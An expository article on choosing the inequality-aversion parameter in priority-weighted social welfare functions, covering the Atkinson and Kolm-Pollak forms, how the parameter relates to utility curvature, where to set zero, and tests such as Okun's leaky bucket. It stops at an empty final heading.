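# Choosing the inequality-aversion parameter in priority-weighted social welfare functions

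## How the weighting formula works

A social welfare function ranks outcomes, such as the results of two rival tax schedules, by how well off each person is in each. A priority-weighted social welfare function adds up people's well-being, health or income after giving more weight to gains for those who have less. Economists have used such functions since about 1970, mainly in the theory of taxation and the measurement of inequality. Philosophers call the underlying idea prioritarianism. In the standard version, one number, the inequality-aversion parameter, sets how much more weight the worse off get.

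In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim begin with two people, Andre and Beatrice. Andre is worse off, and a policy can raise either person's well-being by the same amount. A utilitarian, who simply adds up well-being, is indifferent between the two options because the total rises equally. A prioritarian gives the gain to Andre because he is worse off.

To turn that preference into arithmetic, the prioritarian passes each person's level x through a curve g before adding:

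W = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)

The curve g always rises, so a benefit to anyone increases the sum W, the priority-weighted total. The curve also flattens as it rises (it is strictly concave), so the same gain adds more to W when it starts from a lower level. A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains why so many people use this form. Suppose a ranking meets five conditions: every gain counts as an improvement, people's identities make no difference, lossless transfers that narrow the gap between a richer and a poorer person count as improvements, people whose levels are the same under both options do not affect the ranking, and tiny changes do not reverse it. Then the ranking must be given by a priority-weighted total for some curve g.

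The theorem does not specify the shape of the curve g, which can change how outcomes are ranked. Thomas Nagel imagined a parent of two children, one healthy and one seriously ill, who must move either to a city, where the ill child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Derek Parfit later added numbers. In the city the healthy child is at 20 and the ill child at 10, and in the suburb they are at 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger sum, 34 against 30, but whether it also has the larger weighted total depends on how sharply g bends.

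### The Atkinson form

Most applied work uses a family of curves that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. With the inequality-aversion parameter written γ (gamma), the total is

W = Σ x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for γ ≥ 0 and γ ≠ 1

W = Σ ln x, for γ = 1

Dividing by 1−γ ensures that each person's contribution rises with x even when γ is above 1. In that case x^(1−γ) shrinks as x grows, but 1−γ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the direction. At γ = 2, for instance, each person contributes −1/x, which rises towards zero as x grows. The totals are then negative, but only comparisons between totals matter. At γ = 1 the divisor would be zero, so the formula uses ln x instead. This fits with the other cases because subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) from every term doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, and the resulting term, (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), approaches ln x as γ approaches 1.

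The weight on a small gain is the slope of the curve at the recipient's level. Differentiating x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) brings the exponent down to the front, where it cancels the divisor, and the result is

weight = x^(−γ)

If one person has k times as much as another, a small gain to the poorer person counts k^γ times as much as an equal gain to the richer one, where γ is the inequality-aversion parameter.

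| γ | Weight on someone with half as much as another | Weight on someone with a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 |

The same values of γ produce moderate-looking weights in the second column and much larger ones in the third. Anyone who chooses γ = 3 by considering a person with half as much also accepts a thousandfold weight for a person with a tenth as much.

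These ratios are exact only for very small gains, because the weight falls as the recipient gains more. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) use this point in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* to criticize the usual way of explaining the parameter. At γ = 2, raising someone from 10 to 20 adds 1/10 − 1/20 = 0.05 to the total, and raising someone else from 20 to 30 adds 1/20 − 1/30, or about 0.017. The first gain therefore counts three times as much as the second, although the table gives a ratio of 4 for a person with half as much.

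In Nagel's example, the suburb still ranks above the city at γ = 1. Ranking by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking by the product, and the suburb's product (25 × 9 = 225) is larger than the city's (20 × 10 = 200). The city ranks higher only when γ exceeds about 1.88. A parent who feels sure about the city, and who accepts both Parfit's numbers and the Atkinson form, is committed to a fairly steep weighting, perhaps without realizing it.

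### The equally distributed equivalent and the Atkinson index

A total such as −0.125 means little to anyone. Atkinson's remedy was to translate it back into the units of the thing weighted. The equally distributed equivalent is the level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. To find it, average the transformed levels and then undo the transformation:

equally distributed equivalent = [ (1/n) Σ x^(1−γ) ]^(1/(1−γ))

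At γ = 1 this becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n levels. The Atkinson index of inequality is the proportion by which the equivalent falls short of the ordinary mean:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent / mean)

Take two people, one with 10 and one with 40. Their mean is 25.

| γ | Calculation | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
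| 0 | (10 + 40) / 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | √(10 × 40) | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 / (1/10 + 1/40) | 16 | 0.36 |

At γ = 1, giving both people 20 is as good as the actual 10 and 40, although the total is 40 instead of 50. An evaluator with that value would give up a fifth of all income to have the rest shared equally, and at γ = 2 would give up more than a third. The two people's incomes are the same in every row, so an Atkinson index can't be interpreted without knowing γ. Atkinson intended this. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes the merit of his approach as basing the measure on explicit value judgements, which he ascribed to a hypothetical independent judge.

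Rearranging the definition of the Atkinson index shows that the equally distributed equivalent equals the mean × (1 − Atkinson index). *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) uses this identity to connect two ways of building fairness into a learning system. A designer can maximise the equivalent directly, or maximise the mean while keeping an inequality index below a cap. Under suitable mathematical conditions, the first method amounts to the second with the cap chosen automatically, so a designer who picks γ in effect picks the cap.

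At γ = 0 every weight is 1 and W is the plain sum. As γ grows, the lowest level comes to dominate the calculation. For the pair with 10 and 40, the equivalent is about 13.7 at γ = 3 and about 10.8 at γ = 10, and it approaches 10, the level of the worst off, as γ grows without bound. Economists call that limit maximin and often associate it with John Rawls. Philosophers more often discuss leximin, a refinement that compares the worst off first and moves to the second worst off only to break a tie. No finite γ reaches either rule, because a given gain to someone better off still outweighs a small enough loss to the worst off.

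### Doubling everyone's level, or adding the same amount

Many other curves rise and flatten, but the Atkinson family is popular because multiplying everyone's level by the same number never changes the ranking of outcomes. If every x becomes kx, each term in the total is multiplied by k^(1−γ), so all totals change in the same proportion. (At γ = 1, each total instead gains the same constant, n ln k.) For example, compare an outcome in which two people have 2 each with one in which they have 1 and 4. The equal outcome ranks higher when γ is above 1, and the unequal one ranks higher when γ is below 1. The same holds for 6 and 6 against 3 and 12, where every level is three times as high.

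For income, the appeal is practical, because a ranking of policies should not change when the analyst switches from pounds to pence. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, makes the corresponding argument for well-being, which has no natural unit. If the ranking depended on the unit, we would first have to find the correct unit, and it is hard to believe that one exists. The Atkinson curves are the only priority-weighted family whose rankings do not depend on the unit, which is why Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who helped bring these functions into policy analysis, favours them.

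The drawback of this property is that the weights depend on ratios between levels, which are meaningful only if the zero point is. If the two people at 10 and 40 each gain 100, the poorer person's relative weight at γ = 2 drops from 16 to about 1.6. For negative levels, the formula is either undefined or gives perverse results, and when γ is 1 or more it cannot handle a level of zero either. Nebel proves that no priority-weighted total can keep the doubling property over both positive and negative levels, and concludes that the Atkinson family should be rejected, since some lives may be bad enough to fall below zero. This objection is much weaker for income, which is rarely negative.

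Harms such as pollution pose a related difficulty because more of them is worse. Counting parts per billion of clean air instead of pollutant makes unequal exposures look almost equal. Exposures of 10 and 40 become 999,999,990 and 999,999,960, whose ratio is almost 1. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* warns that the index can then shrink to within rounding error, even when the difference in exposure matters greatly to the people breathing the air.

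The main alternative is the Kolm-Pollak form, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Theory of Prioritarianism*, count it and the Atkinson form as the two principal families. Its total is

W = −Σ e^(−βx), with β > 0

The relative weight on the poorer of two people is e raised to the power β times the gap between them, so only the absolute gap matters. Adding the same amount to everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, and negative levels cause no trouble. Doubling everyone's level, on the other hand, can reverse the ranking. The contrast shows up in the weight on the poorer person of a pair:

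| Levels | Atkinson, γ = 1 | Kolm-Pollak, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 20 and 80 (both doubled) | 4 | 20.1 |
| 110 and 140 (100 added to both) | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Because β multiplies a level, it has units. An analyst who switches from pounds to pence has to divide β by 100 to keep the same ranking, and a value of β from one study can't be interpreted in another unless one knows what the first study measured and in which units. The parameter γ is a pure number, so its values are easier to reuse across studies, which probably explains much of why it dominates in practice.

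### One parameter under several symbols

Different fields write the Atkinson parameter differently, and computer scientists run the scale backwards.

| Symbol | Where it appears | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Prioritarian philosophy and policy analysis | γ |
| ε | The literature on inequality indices | γ = ε |
| η | Work on income, including Fleurbaey and Zambrano | γ = η, with income as the quantity weighted |
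| α | "α-fair" sharing of capacity in communication networks | γ = α |
| p | Power means in computer science | γ = 1 − p |

The power mean of a list of levels equals its equally distributed equivalent, with p = 1−γ. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) uses it to judge algorithms that learn by trial and error on a sequence of people, such as patients in a clinical trial. A plain average would let good results for later patients offset poor results for the first ones. The power mean is the plain average at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, as p → 0 (γ = 1). As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the level of the worst off. The paper writes q for −p when p is negative, so that γ = 1 + q. Power means are also common in work on AI, and *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) lists AI alignment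 among their applications.

One trap remains. Fleurbaey and Zambrano use α for the Kolm-Pollak parameter, written β above, and no formula converts that number into a γ.

### Where the form came from

The British economist Hugh Dalton developed most of these ideas fifty years before Atkinson. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), he argued that inequality matters because it wastes welfare, just as uneven rainfall matters to a farmer because it reduces the crop. He therefore measured inequality as the welfare an equal distribution would yield, divided by the welfare people actually get. He first considered welfare equal to log x, where x is income, so that every 10 per cent rise in income adds the same amount of welfare. He thought this overstated the welfare from large incomes and preferred c − 1/x, under which welfare approaches a ceiling of c. Apart from constants, these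 are the Atkinson curves for γ = 1 and γ = 2.

Dalton's ratio, however, has the awkward feature that it can change when all incomes rise by the same proportion. With the logarithm, and welfare set to zero at an income of 1, the ratio for incomes of 10 and 40 is 1.074. If both incomes double, it falls to 1.060. Dalton accepted this as a real reduction in inequality. In a footnote, he considered dividing the arithmetic mean of incomes by the geometric mean, which would give a ratio that doesn't change under doubling, but he dismissed it as an "inferior" measure. Atkinson's index at γ = 1 is one minus the inverse of this arithmetic-to-geometric ratio.

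In 1970, Atkinson compared the equivalent income with the mean income, whereas Dalton had compared amounts of welfare. Atkinson then required that the index stay the same when all incomes rise in proportion, which narrowed the possible curves to the power family. Kolm had published closely related ideas in 1969, but Adler and Norheim record that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.

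Philosophers came to the idea later, when Parfit defended what he called the Priority View in a 1991 lecture. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compared it to altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and would struggle just as much if nobody were below them. Likewise, a person's weight in a priority-weighted total depends only on their own level of well-being. Parfit used no formula, but later writers found that Atkinson's already fitted if they applied it to well-being instead of income. The curve then describes how much a unit of welfare should count once somebody has it, whereas Dalton's curves described how money turns into welfare.

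## Deciding what is being weighted

Any positive quantity can go into the Atkinson formula, and the same parameter value means something different for each one. Suppose Beatrice's income is four times Andre's, and an analyst sets the inequality-aversion parameter to 1. If the analyst is weighting income, a pound for Andre counts four times as much as a pound for Beatrice. If the analyst is weighting well-being instead, and her extra income makes her only twice as well off as Andre, a unit of well-being for him counts twice as much as a unit for her. To compare pounds in this case, we also need to know how much well-being a pound adds to each person's life.

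The elasticity of marginal utility, ρ (rho), describes how fast an extra pound loses value to a person as that person gets richer. At ρ = 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. When the quantity weighted is well-being, the parameter γ (gamma) describes how much priority an evaluator gives to people who have less of it. Income inequality aversion, η (eta), combines the two and describes how fast the weight on an extra pound falls as the recipient's income rises. Kaplow (2010), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, stresses that ρ and γ differ in kind. Economists can estimate ρ from behaviour, such as how people act when their income is at risk, whereas γ is a value judgement.

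### The formula linking ρ, γ and η

Suppose a person with income c has well-being

u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with ρ below 1

An extra pound then adds c^(−ρ) units of well-being. The evaluator multiplies each unit by the priority weight u^(−γ). Since u is proportional to c^(1−ρ), that priority weight is proportional to c^(−γ(1−ρ)). Multiplying the two gives the weight on a pound:

c^(−ρ) × c^(−γ(1−ρ)) = c^(−[ρ + γ(1−ρ)])

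The exponent is the income inequality aversion, so

η = ρ + γ(1−ρ)

If ρ = 0.5, well-being is 2√c, so Andre, with £10,000, has 200 units and Beatrice, with £40,000, has 400. An extra pound adds 0.01 units to his well-being and 0.005 to hers, or twice as much for him. If γ = 1, each extra unit for him also counts twice as much, because he has half her well-being. A pound for Andre therefore counts four times as much as a pound for Beatrice. This equals the ratio of their incomes, which is consistent with the formula's result, η = 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.

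The formula multiplies γ by 1−ρ because well-being is less unequal than income. Here a fourfold gap in income is a twofold gap in well-being, so a given γ adds less weight to the worse off than it would if applied directly to income. The table shows η for other combinations.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
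| ρ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |

The column for γ = 1 never changes, because the logarithm of a power of income is a multiple of the logarithm of income. An evaluator who chooses γ = 1 therefore doesn't need to know ρ to find η, as long as ρ is below 1. With any other γ, an error in ρ causes an error in the weights on money.

### When ρ is 1 or more

Kaplow thought that most economists' central estimates of ρ lay between 1 and 2, but the formula fails in that range. At ρ = 2 and γ = 2 it gives η = 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, as though two reasons for favouring the poor cancelled out. Once ρ exceeds 1, c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) is negative at every income (at ρ = 2 it is −1/c), and the Atkinson form does not work for negative levels. At ρ = 1 well-being is ln c, which is negative for incomes below 1.

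The remedy is to choose an income c₀ at which well-being counts as zero, and to measure everyone's well-being as u(c) − u(c₀). Subtracting a constant doesn't change how much well-being an extra pound adds, and it gives everyone with an income above c₀ a positive level of well-being. Adler and Treich (2015) note in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that c₀ cannot be zero when ρ is 1 or more, because u(c) then falls without limit as c approaches zero.

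After this repair η is no longer a single number. Kaplow's general rule is

η = ρ + γ × (percentage rise in well-being when income rises by 1 per cent)

If ρ is below 1 and well-being is zero at zero income, that percentage is 1−ρ for everyone, which gives the simple formula again. If well-being is logarithmic, the percentage is 1/ln(c/c₀), which is very large when income is just above c₀ and shrinks as income grows.

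Kaplow illustrates this with incomes of $10,000 and $100,000, ρ = 1 and γ = 1. The poorer person gains ten times as much well-being from an extra dollar. Their well-being levels are ln 10,000 = 9.2 and ln 100,000 = 11.5, a ratio of 1.25, so adding priority to the worse off raises the weight on the poorer person's dollar from 10 to only 12.5. If the analyst enters the same incomes in thousands of dollars, however, the weight becomes 20, because the income at which well-being is zero has moved from $1 to $1,000.

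| Income at which well-being is zero | Richer person's well-being as a multiple of the poorer's | Weight on a dollar for the poorer person |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| $1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| $5,000 | 4.3 | 43 |
| $10,000 | infinite | infinite |

Kaplow does not think analysts are free to choose any row of the table. The zero point could be the income below which life would not be worth living, and what people pay to reduce their risk of death is evidence of that income. Kaplow infers that for people far above it, γ adds little to ρ unless γ is very large. The dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians would then matter more for designing income support for the very poor than for dividing taxes between the middle class and the rich. Kaplow's inference is sound only if c₀ is low relative to most people's incomes. In the table, a zero point at half the poorer person's income makes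 the weight more than four times what ρ alone would give.

### Borrowed values and double counting

An analyst who needs γ and has only an estimate of η may be tempted to use it as it stands. For ρ below 1, the correct conversion is

γ = (η − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Suppose people's choices about incomes imply η = 0.5, and ρ is also 0.5. Then γ is zero, because the choices are fully explained by money mattering less to the rich. An analyst who weights well-being with γ = 0.5 would be attributing to people an aversion to inequality in well-being that they did not show. If η is 1.5 instead, the correct γ is 2, so using 1.5 would be too low. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, remark that economists usually attribute such curvature over incomes to the falling value of money, not to aversion to inequality. Their estimate of 0.48, from a British survey about life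 satisfaction, is a value of γ. They observe that some estimates for income are of similar size, but those are values of η. With ρ = 0.5, a γ of 0.48 corresponds to an η of 0.74.

Double counting happens when ρ enters the calculation twice. If one person has a quarter of another's income, a pound for the poorer person counts 8 times as much at η = 1.5. At ρ = 0.5, a factor of 2 within that 8 reflects how much more the pound adds to that person's well-being. An analyst who first converts pounds into well-being and then applies the weight of 8 ends up with 16, which is what η = 2 would give. This mistake is easy to miss when a study measures a policy's benefits in points of life satisfaction. The points already include the larger effect of £100 on a poor household, so weighting them by household income counts that effect again.

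Kaplow also objects that choosing η directly mixes facts with values. His example is the economist Nicholas Stern, who wrote in 1976 that he preferred η = 2, which means that the social value of extra income falls with the square of income. Insisting on η = 2 would imply that a plain sum of well-being is not egalitarian enough if ρ turned out to be close to 0, but too egalitarian if ρ turned out to be above 2. An ethical principle should not be reversed by a better estimate of how people respond to risk. Stating ρ and γ separately avoids this, because new evidence about ρ then changes η but not the value judgement.

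### The case for using ρ alone

Many economists would set γ to zero, so that ρ alone determines the aversion to inequality. Their reasons go back to John Harsanyi, who in 1953 imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of becoming any person in them. He argued that a rational chooser maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. With equal chances, that is the average utility of the population. The utility function already includes the chooser's caution about ending up poor, through ρ, so no further adjustment through γ is needed.

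Two years later Harsanyi reached the same result without the imagined lottery. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) states the theorem with two assumptions, that the individuals and a moral observer all rank gambles by expected utility and that the observer respects unanimous preferences. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

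Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020) report in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation* that most economists think such arguments have essentially settled the matter. James Mirrlees's 1971 paper, which founded modern optimal tax theory, allowed for a second curve on top of individual utility, but its main calculations used the plain sum. Mirrlees explained in 1982 that, because he was a utilitarian, he had meant even the second curve as part of the utility function. The plain sum still takes account of poverty. With the logarithmic utility that Mirrlees used, an extra pound for someone with a tenth of another person's consumption gets ten times the weight of an extra pound for that other person.

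Tuomala and Weinzierl add that economists like ρ because evidence can arguably settle its value, whereas choosing γ requires a value judgement. This is a weak reason for leaving γ out, since setting it to zero is also a value judgement.

A more serious objection is that priority weights can overrule everybody's preferences. The philosopher Voorhoeve describes such a case in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's 2012 book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a safe policy gives Arthur and Bob 0.8 units of well-being each, while under a risky policy a coin toss decides who gets 1 and who gets 0.62. Each has an expected well-being of 0.81 under the risky policy, so both prefer it. At γ = 1, the evaluator compares the products of their well-being levels, which are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the safe policy and 1 × 0.62 = 0.62 for the risky one, and so chooses the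 safe policy even though neither of them prefers it.

Adler accepts this result because, however the coin lands, one person will have 1 and the other 0.62, and an evaluator who knew the outcome would prefer 0.8 for both. Arthur and Bob both prefer the gamble only because neither knows who will lose. Voorhoeve finds this answer plausible but changes the case so that it no longer applies. Bob now has 0.8 whatever happens, and Arthur can have either 0.8 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0.62. The gamble gives Arthur an expected 0.81 and doesn't affect Bob, yet maximizing the priority-weighted total at γ = 1 still rules it out, even though there is no conflict between the two people to justify this. A prioritarian can avoid this problem by weighting each person's expected well-being instead of the final outcomes, but must then approve the risky policy in the original case, which Adler considers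 worse whichever way the coin lands.

Prioritarians also have their own argument against utilitarianism. If Arthur and Bob can have either 9 and 2 or 8 and 3, Adler thinks Bob has the stronger claim to the disputed unit simply because he is worse off. When the economist Partha Dasgupta dismissed prioritarianism as ad hoc, Adler and Treich replied that utilitarians reject only one of the five conditions behind priority-weighted totals, the Pigou-Dalton principle about transfers. Their reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it does not refute Harsanyi, because the two sides disagree about this condition.

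Mongin records that Amartya Sen and others rejected Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish the sum that Harsanyi derives from his further claim that this sum is the utilitarian one. The utilities in the theorem describe choices between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. If each person's utility were the logarithm of their well-being, Harsanyi's sum would be a priority-weighted total with γ = 1.

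The theorem therefore gives a strong reason for γ = 0 only to someone who accepts that choices between gambles measure well-being and who will not overrule unanimous preferences about risky prospects. For such a person, η equals ρ, and only its value remains to be estimated. Anyone who finds Bob's claim to the disputed unit stronger needs a positive γ and has to answer Voorhoeve's second case.

### Where to put zero

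Utility estimated from gambles has no natural zero, just as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has none. Moving the zero doesn't affect a utilitarian comparison of outcomes for the same people, because it adds the same amount to every total. But it does affect Atkinson weights, which depend on ratios of utility levels.

Layard and Oparina's value of 0.48 applies to a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. Using the weights at the starting levels, a point gained from level 2 counts (9/2)^0.48, or 2.1, times as much as a point gained from level 9. Moving the scale's zero changes this ratio, although nothing about either person changes. Raising the zero by one puts the two people at 1 and 8, and the ratio becomes 8^0.48, or 2.7. Lowering the original zero by five puts them at 7 and 14, and the ratio becomes 1.4.

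The choice of zero also affects which γ fits a given set of weights. If survey respondents think that the point gained from level 2 counts 2.1 times as much, an analyst who places the zero one step higher needs a γ of about 0.35 to reproduce their view. The respondents' answers determine the weights, but γ describes those weights only in combination with a particular zero, so an analyst who adopts the 0.48 figure also has to adopt the zero that goes with it.

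Adler has proposed more than one way of setting the zero point of well-being. Voorhoeve reports that Adler's 2012 book sets it at a life that an evaluator judging on behalf of the person living it would consider no better and no worse than never existing. This gives zero a clear meaning but leaves the Atkinson form open to Nebel's objection that some lives may fall below zero.

Adler and Treich start instead from how the formula behaves near zero. As a person's level approaches zero, the weight on a small gain grows without limit for any positive γ. They call zero the point of absolute priority and suggest putting it at or below the lowest level that can occur in the outcomes being compared. For consumption, that means at or below what a person needs to stay alive. They treat the proposal as open to dispute because a very low zero can produce odd ratios between the lives above it. Nebel notes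 that Adler does not commit to any zero in his 2019 textbook.

An analyst could avoid the question by resetting zero each time to the worst level among the available options, but Nebel shows that an option nobody would choose could then reverse the decision. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. With zero at their present level and γ = 0.5, the evaluator compares √1 + √1 = 2 with √0 + √3 = 1.73 and helps both. Adding a third option that would make both of them 100 units worse off moves zero down to that level. The comparison becomes √101 + √101 = 20.10 against √100 + √103 = 20.15, and the evaluator helps only Bob.

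For life satisfaction, the bottom of the scale is a workable zero because nobody can score below it. The formula then gives infinite weight to a very small gain for someone who scores 0. With γ at 0.48, though, a whole point from 0 to 1 counts only about 5.7 times as much as a point from 9 to 10. Layard and Oparina asked only about gains from level 2 upwards, so the weights at the very bottom come from the formula rather than from their respondents' answers.

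### One parameter for risk, time and inequality

In many economic models, especially those of climate policy, the inequality-aversion parameter η also determines attitudes to risk and to the future. These models apply the same function, c^(1−η)/(1−η), to all consumption and add up the results over people, years and possible states of the world, weighting each state by its probability. At η = 2, an even chance of consuming 10 or 40 is worth the same as a certain 16, which is also the equally distributed equivalent when one person consumes 10 and another 40. With the same η, if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, a gain one year later counts about 4 per cent less because the people who receive it are richer.

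A modeller who raises η out of concern for today's poor therefore also gives less weight to climate damage suffered by richer future generations. Separating γ from ρ does not remove this effect. Adler and Treich show that when consumption is growing, a prioritarian discounts future gains more steeply than a utilitarian. With 2 per cent growth, ρ = 1 and γ = 1, their formula gives a discount rate of about 2.9 per cent a year if people now consume ten times the zero-point level, and about 4.9 per cent if they consume twice that level. The utilitarian rate, with no discounting for time itself, is 2 per cent in both cases.

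One argument for keeping a single value is that a gap between two people should matter equally whether they live at the same time or a century apart. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, find this position appealing and extend it to people in different uncertain states of the world. Harsanyi's imagined lottery also supports a single value, since it turns inequality between people into a risk for one chooser.

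Del Campo and colleagues object that aversion to risk is a feature of individual preferences, which researchers can in principle measure, while inequality aversion concerns how consumption ought to be shared. People also seem to treat the two separately. *Siblings, not triplets*, a 2009 survey of more than 3,000 people, found only weak correlations between their attitudes to risk, inequality and time. A utilitarian may reply that the respondents were inconsistent, but the result makes it unsafe to infer people's views about inequality from their choices about insurance or saving.

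Several models separate the parameters. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published one in 1989 that separates risk from time. In 2019, David Anthoff and Johannes Emmerling separated inequality within a period from inequality between periods. They use one parameter to convert each period's unequal consumption into an equally distributed equivalent, and another to combine those equivalents across periods. In 2020, Loïc Berger and Emmerling separated risk, time and inequality within a single function. With a function of this kind, a modeller can give more weight to the poor of one generation without changing the discount rate or the degree of risk aversion.

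## Testing a value against the transfers it approves

Few people have a view on whether income inequality aversion, η, should be 1 or 2, but most have views on whether a particular transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is worth making. Each value of η implies that some transfers are worth making and others are not. An evaluator can therefore work out these implications and reject the value if they are unacceptable.

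### Okun's leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun imagined taxing the richest 5 per cent of American families, who had about $45,000 a year each after tax, to give money to the poorest fifth, who had about $5,000. Each rich family would pay $4,000, and since there were four times as many poor families, each of those could get $1,000 if nothing were lost. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, and the leak stands for administrative costs and the harm that taxes and grants do to economic incentives. Okun asked his readers how large a leak they would accept. *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*, published by The Incidental Economist, reprints the passage in which he told them that their answer "cannot be right or wrong". His own limit was 60 per cent, which would leave $400 for each poor family.

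To connect such an answer with η, suppose that the donor is r times as rich as the recipient and that the transfer is very small. If a share b leaks away, each dollar from the donor delivers 1 − b dollars to the recipient. With weights of income^(−η), a dollar counts r^η times as much for the recipient as for the donor, so the transfer is an improvement as long as

(1 − b) × r^η > 1

The tolerable leak, meaning the largest share that can disappear before the transfer stops being an improvement, is therefore

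tolerable leak = 1 − r^(−η)

| η | Donor twice as rich (r = 2) | Donor five times as rich (r = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 96% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.2% |

At higher values of η, the tolerable leaks bunch together near 100 percent, which makes those values look more alike than they are. If the donor is five times as rich as the recipient, going from η = 2 to η = 3 raises the tolerable leak by only about 3 percentage points. But the most the evaluator would take from the donor to give the recipient one dollar rises from $25 to $125.

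The formula also runs backwards. Someone who accepts a leak of up to b has

η = ln(1 / (1 − b)) / ln r

Okun's rich families had nine times the income of his poor ones, so the 60 per cent leak he accepted implies an η of ln 2.5 / ln 9, or about 0.42. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) gets 0.43 by using the actual sums of $4,000 and $400. The implied value depends on the incomes as well as the leak. If the donor had been only twice as rich, the same 60 per cent would have implied a value of 1.32. A person who would answer "60 per cent" whatever the two incomes were does not have a constant η.

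### Small and large transfers

Like the weights behind it, the formula is exact only for very small amounts. If one family has $45,000, another has $5,000, and η is 0.5, the tolerable leak on the first dollar transferred is 67 per cent. For a single transfer that makes the two families equal, it is only 40 per cent. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that the evaluator would be indifferent between the present incomes and $20,000 each, which means the rich family would give up $25,000 and the poor family would gain $15,000.

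The same effect appears if we fix the leak and solve for η. When 60 per cent of the money disappears, a tiny transfer between these two families is worth making if η is at least 0.42. A transfer large enough to leave both with the same amount, about $16,400, is worth making only if η is at least about 0.85.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano think that this discrepancy affects which values people will accept. The usual explanation of η = 2 is that three quarters of a transfer may be wasted when the donor is twice as rich as the recipient, which sounds extravagant. The same value sounds milder when described through larger transfers. Suppose the two people have $40,000 and $20,000, and the richer person's income falls by the same percentage as the poorer person's rises. At 10 per cent, the donor loses $4,000 and the recipient gains $2,000, so half of the money is lost. An evaluator with η = 2 approves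 every such exchange until the two incomes meet.

### Proportional transfers

Fleurbaey and Michel (2001), in *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth*, formulated the principle that lowering a richer person's level by some percentage and raising a poorer person's by the same percentage is always an improvement, provided the richer person does not end up below the poorer one. Dubois (2016), in *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter*, proved that the Atkinson form satisfies this principle only if the parameter is above 2.

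The example with $40,000 and $20,000 shows where the 2 comes from. The largest exchange the principle covers is one third, which brings both people to $26,667. That is the equally distributed equivalent of the two incomes at η = 2, so an evaluator who uses η = 2 is indifferent to the exchange. An evaluator who uses a lower value would reject it. At η = 1, where the ranking follows the product of the incomes, the evaluator rejects every proportional exchange, however small, because it lowers the product. A 10 per cent exchange, for example, multiplies the product by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

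In a weaker version of the principle, the percentages refer to people's incomes after the transfer. If the donor ends up with $36,000 and the recipient with $24,000, and each income changed by 10 per cent of its final amount, the donor has lost $3,600 and the recipient has gained $2,400. Only a third of the donor's loss leaked away. The product of the incomes has risen from 39,600 × 21,600 to 36,000 × 24,000. Transfers of this kind always raise the product, so the weaker principle holds whenever the parameter is 1 or more.

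Dubois illustrates the difference with incomes in Montpellier in 2012. Households in the second tenth of the distribution had about €11,810, and those in the ninth had €35,644. If a richer household gives up 4 per cent of its income so that a poorer one gains 4 per cent of its own, the richer household loses €1,426 and the poorer one gains €472, so 67 per cent of the money is lost in the transfer. With an inequality-aversion parameter of 1, the transfer slightly lowers social welfare, because the poorer household would have to gain €492 to offset the richer one's loss, but with a parameter of 1.5 it raises welfare.

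The stronger principle is appealing because people commonly think about income changes in percentages. But when the gap between incomes is wide, it is harder to accept. Anyone who holds it has to approve taking $50,000 from a person with $1 million to give $500 to a person with $10,000, since each sum is 5 per cent of that person's income. Someone who finds that wasteful has a reason to doubt the principle, and therefore the bound of 2.

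### Solidarity and envy

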